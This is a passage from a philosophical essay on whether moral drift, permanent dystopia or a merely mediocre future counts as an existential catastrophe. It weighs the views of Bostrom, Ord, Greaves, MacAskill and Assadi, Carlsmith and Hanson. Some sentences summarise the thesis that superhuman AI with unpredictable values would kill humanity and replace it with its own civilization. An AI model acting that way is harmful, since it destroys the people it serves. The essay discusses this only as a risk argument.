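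The argument about permanent limits is partly right. Most genocides have not destroyed most of humanity's future. But a massacre that kills a small share of humanity can still have very large effects if it removes an alternative. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, so later Europeans could not grow up among Cathars and decide that they were right.

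Greaves defines existential catastrophe by the value lost, not the number of victims, so a genocide could qualify. Suppose everyone in the drifted world holds the ceremony except five thousand islanders, who let their parents grow old. While the islanders survive, there is a 60% chance that the rest of the world will eventually follow their example. Then their neighbours kill them all, and the chance of recovery falls to 5%. If the future is worth 100 with recovery and nothing without it, the killing reduces its expected value from 60 to 5, a loss of 92%.

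## By whose values drift is a loss

Someone who told the people in the drift case that their civilization had suffered a catastrophe would puzzle them. They enjoy their lives, they look forward to the ceremony, and they think their ancestors were sentimental about the old. To call their world a catastrophe anyway, one needs an argument such as this:

1. The values of the people in the drift case differ greatly from the right standard.
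2. We should judge the future by the right standard, whatever its inhabitants think.
3. By that standard, the drifted world has lost most of the value it could have had.
4. So the drift is a catastrophe, if it is lasting and worldwide.

One objection is that nobody needs an outside standard, because a world that its own people endorse cannot be a bad one.

### Approval without anyone to benefit

Bostrom's scenario, in which minds replace themselves piece by piece with unconscious modules, is a counterexample. He calls the result "an uninhabited society." The EA Forum entry on dystopia quotes his description of an advanced society full of structures smarter and more intricate than anything today, but with no being whose welfare matters morally.

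This could happen if people handed their work over to AI systems or to copies of human minds running on computers, and computers cannot be conscious. It could also happen if conscious machines were possible but uncompetitive, since it may take less computing power to state a machine's goal explicitly than to guide the machine by pleasure and pain. Either way, the inhabitants might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living, but they would be wrong on any theory that makes well-being depend on consciousness.

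It seems that nobody in this society really approves of it, because a machine that feels nothing can only produce the words. But suppose the last conscious generation all chose to convert themselves into such machines, confident that they would wake up feeling better than ever. They sincerely approved of the change, even though it removed everything good from their world.

The people who accepted the modules would have refused if they had known that the modules feel nothing. The people in the drift case know who dies and how, and needn't be wrong about any such fact. But not everyone affected approves, because a disabled infant has no opinion about the custom that kills it. Similarly, every free person in a society could approve of slavery without the enslaved people approving.

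However, the example of the uninhabited society doesn't show which standard is right. The EA Forum entry notes that such a society might not be a catastrophe for someone whose main moral concern is suffering, since nobody in it suffers.

### Four standards

The drifted world is terrible by the values of people alive now, few of whom would defend killing someone for being disabled or for turning sixty. But if we judge by present values, every later departure from them is a change for the worse, even one that corrects our mistakes. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on how the builders of advanced AI should use their influence, observes that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would rather leave room for growth.

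The drifted world is good by the values of the people who live in it. This standard has some appeal, because it is their world, and outsiders who tell contented people that they are badly off have often been wrong. But it cannot compare futures that have different inhabitants. Suppose people in a world without the ceremony rate their own world at 90 and the drifted one at 10, while the drifted people do the reverse. Each world then scores 90 by its own inhabitants' values, so the standard gives no reason to prefer either. A world with no people has no score, so the standard also cannot explain why extinction would be bad. It would also count a society as excellent if a dictator had designed his subjects to adore him.

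A third possible standard is what people would value after ideal reflection, if they knew all the relevant facts, had heard every argument and could think for as long as they liked. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this kind of standard in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He argues, against a critic, that a man called Bob can believe abortion is wrong even if Bob's own morality doesn't prohibit it. Yudkowsky thinks of a person's morality as an idealized process of thought, and Bob can be mistaken about where that process would lead him. A woman in the drift case might be wrong about her own values in the same way, if she would have put her love for her mother first after thinking it through.

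It is unclear whether everyone would reach the same values after reflection. In the online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant denies that there is a "single attractor" for all human values. Another doubts that a Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and pain, would still disagree after reflection. He argues that Catholicism is false and that Catholics could keep their faith only by avoiding certain simple, true thoughts. His argument holds for values that depend on false beliefs about the world, but contempt for people who cannot work may not depend on any such belief. The result may also vary with how people reflect, since someone determined to protect a conviction will reach different values from someone willing to drop it.

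Finally, there may be moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If the killing is wrong as a matter of moral fact, the drifted world is terrible and everyone in it is mistaken, just as a whole society can be mistaken about the distance to the Moon. But people who appeal to moral facts may turn out to be in the wrong too. Even if such facts exist, people may not act on them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, imagines an immortal dictator who learns what is good and does not care. A dictator who suspected that this knowledge would change what he wanted might make sure he never acquired it.

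| Standard | Verdict on the drift case |
|---|---|
| Values of people alive now | Terrible |
| Values of the drifted people | Good |
| What people alive now would value after reflection | Terrible, unless there are good reasons for the killing that everyone has missed |
| What the drifted people would value after reflection | Terrible if reflection leads them to care about the weak, otherwise perhaps good |
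| Moral facts independent of anyone | Terrible if the killing is in fact wrong |

### The argument from ancestors

Anyone who judges the distant future by present values has to consider how earlier people would have judged the present. Hanson remarks in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that as people grow old, they expect new houses, freeways and gadgets, but find that the culture has also changed, apparently down to its deepest values. Over many lifetimes the change is much greater. A Roman householder who owned slaves, honoured his ancestors at a family altar and had legal power over his adult children might think that everything about civilization except its technology had since collapsed.

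The argument from ancestors turns this into a dilemma:

1. Earlier generations would have condemned much of what we value.
2. If a future is a catastrophe whenever its people's values are far enough from those of earlier generations, then our existence was a catastrophe.
3. Our existence was not a catastrophe.
4. So distance from earlier values does not by itself make a future a catastrophe.

The premise to question is that our existence was not a catastrophe, since we are hardly neutral judges of that. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* notes that earlier people do not endorse the loss of their values in later civilizations. We may not miss what the Romans lost because we no longer care about it, and people whose values have drifted don't miss what was lost either.

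Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes only the view that drift is a loss in itself. Someone who thinks the drifted world is bad because its people kill infants is not objecting to its distance from our values, and would say the same if our own ancestors had held the ceremony.

### Replies from progress and from reflection

The obvious reply is that the changes since Rome were moral progress and the drift is not. *Future-proof ethics* takes such progress as a guide and looks for ethical views that will still look good after much more of it. A comment on the essay objects that although moral concern has widened to include more and more of humanity, it has also narrowed to exclude ancestors and ghosts. We don't count this as a loss because we don't think the dead need anything from us, but the Roman householder would say that we have abandoned our own families.

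Any history tends to look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose each of a society's yes-or-no moral opinions has a 10% chance of flipping every century for no reason. The chance that an opinion from *k* centuries ago matches today's is then ½ + ½(0.8)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the society will seem to have moved toward today's opinions even though the changes were random.

| Centuries ago | Opinions that match today's |
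|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

People in this society would look back on a thousand years of accelerating improvement, even though their opinions had changed purely by chance. The same formula applies to the future, so if they could look ahead, they would expect an equally steep decline.

Agreement with our values is therefore not evidence of progress. Better evidence would be that people changed their minds for reasons their opponents could recognize. Abolitionists argued from the suffering of slaves and from scriptures that slaveholders also read. In the drift case, no argument persuaded anyone. This difference matters, but it doesn't guarantee that our values are better, because arguments can also lead a society to bad ones.

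One reply to the dilemma appeals to what people would value after reflection. Perhaps the Roman was wrong about his own values, and would have welcomed abolition if he had understood what slavery was like for slaves and thought about it for long enough. If so, our world is not a catastrophe by the standard he should have used. If we would still reject the ceremony however long we thought about it, the drift toward it differs from the change from Roman values to ours, and the dilemma fails.

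This reply depends on how the Roman's reflection would have gone, which nobody can check. He might have given up slavery and gone on admiring conquest. In that case, some of what he cared about has been lost, and the reply applies to only part of the change.

### Preferring one's own values

One can also accept that our existence was a catastrophe by Roman standards. We judge by our values and the Romans judged by theirs. These judgments don't contradict each other, just as two people can each truly call the other a foreigner. This partiality is consistent, and it lets us oppose the drift case without proving that our values are correct. But the drifted people may be partial to their own values too, so they could make the same argument against us.

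It is also unclear who "we" are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. On that view, a small omission from a set of values can ruin everything. Beings who shared all our values except variety, for example, might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind the claim. Two sets of values can both approve of charity, condemn theft and otherwise agree about familiar situations. But an extremely powerful agent searches a vast range of possible worlds for the one its own values rank highest, and the two sets of values may disagree about worlds so far from ordinary life. The best world according to slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than a world picked at random. Writers on AI call this "extremal Goodhart".

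Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines. He quotes Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about everyday cases because people designed them to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might require everyone to sing hymns forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live inside a machine that simulates a good life. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, these friends are no better from his point of view than a machine that turns the universe into paperclips.

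The same reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future. It would even rule out trusting one's later self, whose values might have changed after reading a book or falling in love. One could avoid this conclusion by showing that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this claim a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis."

He does not conclude that we should trust no one. He thinks many people would create a much better world than one full of paperclips, and that much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with power over everything. People have never shared a single set of values, and they manage to live together partly because laws, incentives and rivals prevent any of them from remaking the world. But he does not think dividing power is enough, since a world split between an agent that only makes staples and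 one that only makes thumbtacks would contain little of value even though it had no dictator. Those who care about what is good need enough power to protect it. In the drift case, power may be very widely shared, but hardly anyone who has it would use it to protect the old values.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a further objection to the fear of other people's values. If it were bad for us whenever powerful beings with different values joined the world, population growth would be bad for us too, because it reduces each person's share of power. Yet the reader doubts that anyone would be better off with 800 million people instead of eight billion. Living among people who disagree with us can be good for us because we can trade with them and learn from them, but in the drifted world nobody with our values is left to benefit.

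### Hanson on changed descendants

Hanson thinks that people who fear for the values of the future often apply their standard unevenly. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI will kill everyone. By his summary, they argue that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was formed. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Similarly, they argue, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and most of what they could want would lead them to kill us. Since joyful minds are rare, the world of these AIs would also contain little of value.

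Hanson objects that this argument applies to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. He divides all future people into a small group, "us", and a large group, "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us. If neither group will be capable of joy, the killing hardly matters. He concludes that the argument proves far too much.

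He therefore rejects its assumptions. He thinks joy seems likely to be common, and that we can infer at least something about what a mind will want from its origins. He also thinks our influence need not all come at the beginning, because there might be a long period in which people respond to how the new minds behave and reward some kinds of behaviour. When some people told him that AI would change faster than human descendants, he answered that culture changes human values quickly too, and that the amount the creatures live through matters, not the number of years that pass. To those who think human desires are harder to reshape, he replied that culture makes people quite pliable.

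This is a serious challenge to anyone who fears machines with strange values but not descendants with equally strange values. It doesn't settle whether to worry about both or neither. If human values will drift until the world is worthless by our standards, people who care about those standards have a reason to try to prevent it.

Hanson also relies on a standard. His confidence that joy is common is relevant only if it matters whether our descendants feel any, and in Bostrom's uninhabited society they would feel none. The drifted world does well by this standard because its people are happy.

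A conversation in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* suggests another way to distinguish harmless changes from worrying ones. Katja says that she would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would not want to stop valuing having food that she enjoys. When Hanson asks for an example of a worrying change, she suggests AI systems that only want to make a profit, and he answers that people already want to make a profit. But she said "only", and most people who want money also want other things. In the drift case, a change from burying the dead to cremating them would be like a new taste in food, because people would be showing the same respect in another way. But the people in that case have lost the concern for others that such customs express.

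### Whether to change future values

People who expect later values to be bad might try to influence them now. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, in the hope that the change will last and affect how later societies use their resources. He thinks this sounds far-fetched, but he mainly argues that it would not be particularly desirable even if possible.

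Christiano's case for restraint is partly about cooperation. People can use their resources to make the future better for everyone, or to get a larger share of it for their own values. Everyone would be better off if nobody fought over shares, so trying to enlarge one's own is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He is also inclined to give some weight to what other people would want on reflection, even where he would want something else. And he doubts that persuasion achieves much. He estimates that if another 10% of the world came to share his values, the effect on later values would improve the future by less than 1%.

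Rival movements can sometimes expect more from cooperating than from competing for control. Suppose two movements each have an even chance of winning complete control of the future, which would be worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each would get 50 on average by competing. If one mostly wants to preserve wilderness on Earth and the other mostly wants to settle space, they could agree to do both and might each get 80. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) recommends moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance as ways to make such bargains easier.

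Applied to drift, Christiano's argument gives us a reason not to treat later people as mere carriers of our values. If we ought to give weight to our neighbours' values when they differ from ours, it is hard to see why the values of people born in a thousand years should count for nothing. But nobody yet wants to live by the values in the drift case, so preventing the drift would frustrate no one's wishes. It wouldn't be a fight over shares either, since nearly everyone alive would oppose the ceremony. The argument is stronger against people who want the future to adopt a view that most of their contemporaries reject.

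Tobias Baumann takes a more favourable view of spreading values in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. He calls it a promising way to do good because it may have a lasting influence on society or its successors, and may inspire more people to work on the issues advocates care most about. Recruiting people could be worthwhile even if Christiano is right that the values themselves are unlikely to last.

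### How much the drifted world has lost

Everyone could agree that the ceremony was a terrible wrong without most of the value of the future being lost. Suppose people would otherwise all live to 85, and the custom kills 3% of infants at birth and everyone else at 60. People then live 0.97 × 60/85, or about 68%, of the years they would have had. If those years are as happy as they would have been, and only happy years count, the loss is about 32%, which is less than half.

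The loss could be smaller still if the Earth can support only a fixed number of people at a time, because each death then makes room for a birth and the total number of years lived stays the same. Someone who cares only about total happiness might then see no loss in the drifted world.

Many people would reject this way of counting for that reason. They think killing someone is worse than failing to create someone, and they may also think that people who feel contempt for the weak have worse lives than they realize. Both judgments make the loss larger, but neither is enough to determine how much larger. To conclude that most value is gone, they would also have to believe that the wrongs outweigh a large part of the good in everyone else's lives.

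Contempt for the weak could also do more damage than the ceremony does. If most future beings were of no use to anyone, as most wild animals are now, how people treated them might matter more than how people treated one another. People who felt nothing for them would have no reason to treat them well.

Carlsmith's discussion of fragile value suggests how even a small difference in values might lead to a near-total loss, but only if someone with enormous power pursues those values to an extreme. The people in the drift case hold ceremonies and otherwise live much as people always have. Most of what makes life good could survive among them, though not for the people they kill, unless they come to remake the world around their contempt or a pleasant world was already far below the best that humanity could have achieved.

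## Whether lost value should be called existential

People could agree on how much value the drifted world has lost and still disagree about whether the loss is existential. Humanity survives in that world and might last as long as it would have without the drift. Some writers reserve "existential" for extinction, so they would not apply it here. Bostrom and Ord apply it to anything about as bad as extinction, even if everyone survives.

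### Keeping the word for extinction

American law uses the narrow sense. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*) defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction." It separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed these risks for the research organization RAND under the Act, use both terms the same way.

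Neither definition mentions how long the harm lasts. A permanent world dictatorship would be a global catastrophe under the Act, but so would a severe pandemic from which everyone recovered within ten years. The drift case might not fit either category, because nobody goes extinct, and the wider definition covers "events or incidents", whereas no single event in the drift case does much harm to civilization. These definitions are reasonable for a law about disasters. An agency that prepares for the Act's examples, which include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, has little use for a category that includes slow changes in moral feeling.

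The forum writer Arepo (2022) defends the narrow use on other grounds in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objecting that under the broad definition an existential catastrophe may have nothing to do with existence. A civilization could last until the end of the universe and still have suffered one, because its people were much less happy than they might have been. Arepo thinks we should ask how long the future will last separately from how good it will be.

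Arepo also objects that using the broad label means taking sides in moral disputes. Suppose everyone came to believe that there is no reason to create extra happy people, and so stayed on Earth and lived happily until the Sun died. Arepo strongly favours moral theories on which extra happy people make the world better, and so thinks these people would be making an enormous mistake. But Arepo considers it biased to call their change of mind an existential catastrophe when nobody alive would see it as any kind of catastrophe.

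On this view, we could also drop the category of unrecoverable dystopia. Ord writes that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity is then much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to fulfil its potential. If so, Arepo argues, most of the loss comes from dying out on Earth long before we had to. Even a ten-million-year delay would be a small loss by comparison if people then recovered and settled the universe. We could therefore treat a dystopia as one more cause of early extinction, and ask how much more likely it makes that outcome.

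That works for a drifted world that stays at home, but not for one that settles the galaxy and holds the ceremony on every planet, because humanity would then last as long as it could. Arepo accepts a similar exception for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death. But Arepo would object to calling that future existential anyway, and thinks Ord considers it implausible.

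### Grouping outcomes by how bad they are

The case for the broad use is that extinction matters largely because of the future it destroys, and other outcomes could destroy almost as much. Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a few survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. An oppressive regime might control the world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without hastening extinction. Anyone deciding which dangers to work on would want to compare all of these with extinction.

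Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential", since many of these catastrophes are not obviously about the existence of anything. She takes this as a reason to pick a different word, but the concept would still need a definition whatever we called it. She also suggests that "existential" could refer to the existence of a flourishing future. That seems a weaker reply, because we can describe almost any loss as the end of something's existence.

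The broad concept of existential catastrophe is also useful to people who doubt that extinction would be so bad, perhaps because they think failing to create future people wrongs nobody. As Greaves points out, they may still regard permanent tyranny as one of the greatest possible catastrophes. If we reserved "existential" for extinction, they would have to use the field's gravest term for an outcome they consider less bad.

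Ord's reason for caring about humanity also supports grouping drift with extinction. In a passage of *The Precipice* that a reader quotes in the discussion of Arepo's post, Ord explains that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so if we fail, the world loses its only known capacity for deliberate moral improvement. In the drift case, people still have this capacity but have stopped using it on the question of whom they may kill. If they never use it again, much of what Ord hoped to save by preventing extinction is gone anyway. Unlike after extinction, however, people might start using it again.

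The broad use of "existential" causes misunderstandings. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a one in six chance of extinction. Writers can easily prevent this by saying "extinction" whenever they mean it.

### A happy world that has lost nearly everything

If we group outcomes by how much value they lose, we have to decide how good the future could have been. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, people bargain instead of going to war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial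 beings hardly suffer.

Humanity could in principle reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If value is proportional to the total amount of happiness, a civilization that used all of them could be about 10<sup>22</sup> times better than a common-sense utopia that used only one. On that view, a permanently happy society around a single star has lost practically all the value it could have had, even though most people would call it a triumph.

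The verdict changes if there is a limit to how good a world can be. MacAskill and Assadi consider bounded total utilitarianism, on which extra wellbeing always makes the world better, but by less and less, and the world's value never passes some maximum. One function with this shape is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(*x*), which rises from 0 toward 1. Suppose common-sense utopia in one star system contains 2 units of wellbeing, so its value is tanh(2), or 0.96. Suppose also that the drifted world has 68% as much wellbeing, the share of happy years left in the earlier calculation about the ceremony.

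| Future | Share of the best possible value, if value is proportional to wellbeing | Share of the best possible value, if value is bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia, one star system | 1 part in 10<sup>22</sup> | 96% |
| Drifted world, one star system | 0.68 parts in 10<sup>22</sup> | 88% |
| Common-sense utopia, every star system | 100% | 100% |
| Drifted world, every star system | 68% | 100% |

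If value is proportional to wellbeing, whether the drifted world is an existential catastrophe depends on whether its people settle space, and hardly at all on the killing. A kind society that stays at home has lost nearly everything, while one that settles every star and keeps the ceremony has lost about a third. If value is bounded in this way, none of the four worlds is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks other people's happiness cannot make up for the wrong of killing will reject both columns.

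MacAskill and Assadi test the intuition with a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction soon and a 0.1% chance of an even better future. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. They take this to suggest that common-sense utopia has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. But for someone who maximizes expected value, refusing the gamble implies only that common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of that value. Such a person could refuse and still think that a world stuck in common-sense utopia had lost 99% of its possible value, which would count as an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold.

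Total utilitarians who see no limit on value accept that the happy society has lost nearly everything. Bostrom's 2013 definition gives a similar result for any society that never reaches technological maturity, however pleasant it is. Cremer and Kemp object to this. They imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, and think many would find it unintuitive to put that future in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Arepo accepts the moral theory but doesn't think the loss should be called existential. MacAskill and Assadi don't take a side, because they find a limit on value intuitive but think it leads to serious problems.

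Greaves's remarks about events suggest that if the happy society simply never gets around to settling space, there may be no event that caused the loss, and so nothing to call a catastrophe. But a total utilitarian will still think the society has missed nearly all the value it could have had.

### Less risk and a worse future

Under the maxipok rule, people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so what counts as existential affects their decisions. If nobody used the label to make decisions, most of this dispute would be about words. MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok in their paper. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, is subtitled "Existential risk isn't everything".

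In their main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, counting a future with a catastrophe as worth zero. The subscript *x* marks the action, and *b* marks a baseline in which one wastes one's time or money. The change in expected value is then

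(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the rest its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose a free future is worth 100 and has a 99% chance of survival, while the world government guarantees survival but lowers the future's value to 95. The government has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 100, or +1, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Expected value therefore falls by 4, from 99 to 95. A permanent loss of 5% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows maxipok ignores it and forms the government.

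The government would be worth having if the risk this century were more than 5%. It would also be worth having if the 1% risk recurred every century for six centuries and only the government could remove it, because humanity would then have only a 94% chance of surviving without it. So the example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not that it often does.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest postponing lock-in or improving what people lock in, as well as reducing existential risk. Governments could write treaties that lapse unless renewed, or temporarily ban space settlement so that nobody divides up space too early. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI.

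### Whether futures come in two clusters

Maxipok would be a good rule if hardly any futures were mediocre. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a precise assumption called Dichotomy, which holds that almost all possible futures are worth either close to nothing or close to some high value, and that nothing we do can produce a future in between.

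Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the odds of reaching the good cluster, and if differences within each cluster are very small by comparison. A 5% difference in value between two good futures, for example, matters more than a 1% risk of extinction.

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while the rest escape. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might end up achieving 90%.

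One possible mechanism is economic. People's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. If future people are extremely rich, even those with only a slight wish to do good might spend nearly all their extra wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish wants are hard to satisfy too. Someone might want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, none can stop accumulating wealth. Even people who spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. In the drift case, people might spend great wealth only on grander ceremonies.

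An upper limit on value would also produce two clusters, if the limit were low enough for almost every surviving civilization to come close to it. But the limit would have to be high enough that humanity is not already close to it, or surviving would add little value. MacAskill and Assadi add that a limit makes the value of helping people today depend on how much wellbeing there was in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems absurd.

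Their most serious objection is that badness does not seem to have a limit. Imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. Making this hell ten times larger seems to make it many times worse. If it makes it ten times worse, a gamble between the larger hell and a painless end to civilization beforehand is better than the certainty of the smaller hell only if the painless end has more than a 90% chance.

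Suppose that goodness has a limit near common-sense utopia but badness grows with the resources devoted to it. With 10<sup>22</sup> star systems available, the worst future would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of that worst future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. People who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction, which directly contradicts maxipok.

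Two clusters could also exist without any limit on value, if the best use of resources were far better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If hedonism is true, valorium might be a kind of computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. A civilization that made anything else would be worth almost nothing compared with one that made valorium. They make this precise by asking whether the best uses are, on average, over a thousand times better than the other likely uses with positive value.

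What matters is how people are likely to use resources, not just how few of the possible arrangements of matter have value. Almost none of those arrangements are working cars either, yet General Motors makes cars. The evidence about how people are likely to use resources is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical strength of the light or sound, and some research suggests that pleasant feelings work in a similar way.

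MacAskill and Assadi also suggest comparing ten years as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as their own best. But human imagination may be a poor guide, since we did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything as important in that time, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to produce than great joy. Other kinds of mind might not have this imbalance. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

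Even if valorium exists, different groups may use resources differently. If groups that want valorium control a third of the star systems and the others produce nothing of value, the future has a third of its possible value and falls in neither cluster. This objection is strongest if a few large groups divide space. If there were thousands of independent groups, about the same share of them might choose valorium in every future that humanity survives, and there would be two clusters again. But people could still change that share by persuading one another before the division, and Dichotomy requires that no action can change it.

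Uncertainty is another reason to doubt Dichotomy, because someone unsure whether futures form two clusters should, on average, expect some futures in between. A defender might answer that two-cluster theories deserve extra weight because more is at stake if they are true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning would give still more weight to theories on which valorium is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary good things. The most extreme theories would then dominate every decision, unless our confidence in them fell as fast as the stakes rose.

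One can also defend maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that the effects of everything except extinction fade in the long run. But that supports a different rule, to maximize the chance that a civilization originating with humans survives. Someone following this rule would have little reason to worry about an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilization. Under the American Act, such an AI would clearly be an existential risk. So even people who reserve the word "existential" for extinction have to specify whether they mean the extinction of humans or of any civilization that originated with them.

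### A strict claim or a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi test a demanding version of maxipok: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be nearly as good at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

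One reply is that Bostrom never claimed this much. He called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. Such a rule is good if people make better decisions with it than with some other rule, so one failure doesn't refute it. Critics have to show that another rule works better in practice. Maxipok has a practical advantage, since rival governments can agree not to kill everyone much more easily than they can agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

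The same reply can use a weaker assumption than Dichotomy. Perhaps most bad things people might lock in would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Those would be existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. There could still be exceptions, such as a future divided equally between a good civilization and a worthless one.

This seems right about what the world-government example can prove, but it defends a more modest rule than the one many people follow. Arepo complains that maxipok has come to resemble an absolute principle, and knows of no rigorous defence of treating it as one. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people instead work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The rights of digital beings are one possible example. But nobody can measure a 0.1%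 change in the value of the whole future, so it is hard to know whether people would choose better by following this advice than by following maxipok.

### Whether the definitions assume a utopia

Cremer and Kemp have a more basic objection to defining existential risk by lost value. They think the definitions belong to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human, that we should maximize the total wellbeing in the universe, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results, and total utilitarians are just some of them. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may be true, but they worry that a small and powerful group would be choosing which risks everybody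 else has to take.

Ord's definition seems to avoid this because it does not specify what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first make themselves safe from existential risk and then work out together what to do with the future, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential before deciding what it consists of. Ord counts a permanent return to foraging as a catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not see why it must be. People who hope to overcome human biology see slower technological progress as a danger, while many others worry about faster progress. Cremer and Kemp add that vague wording can hide such value judgments, even from the researchers who make them.

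They concede part of the answer. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options, whichever of them turned out to be best. So people can know that some things threaten their potential before they know exactly what that potential is, just as parents can protect a child's future without knowing what career the child will choose.

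The expected-value definition also leaves more room for disagreement than this criticism suggests. People who think the future could hardly be better than a sustainable billion-year society on Earth can use that judgment in the formula, which then won't count such a society as a catastrophe. The charge of utopianism applies better to Bostrom's classification, which builds in technological maturity. But if everyone supplies their own values, they will produce different lists of existential risks, and Cremer and Kemp could fairly say that this makes the concept a poor basis for risk assessment.

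Greaves doubts that a definition without value judgments would help much, though she reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw some advantages in one and notes that scientists often avoid openly evaluative terms. With a descriptive definition, people with different values could agree on which events are existential catastrophes but would disagree about how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative one they could agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but would disagree about which events qualify. Neither disagreement is clearly easier to discuss. Greaves suggests keeping the evaluative concept and using it to pick out particular dangers, such as lock-in through AI, which scientists can then study in descriptive terms.

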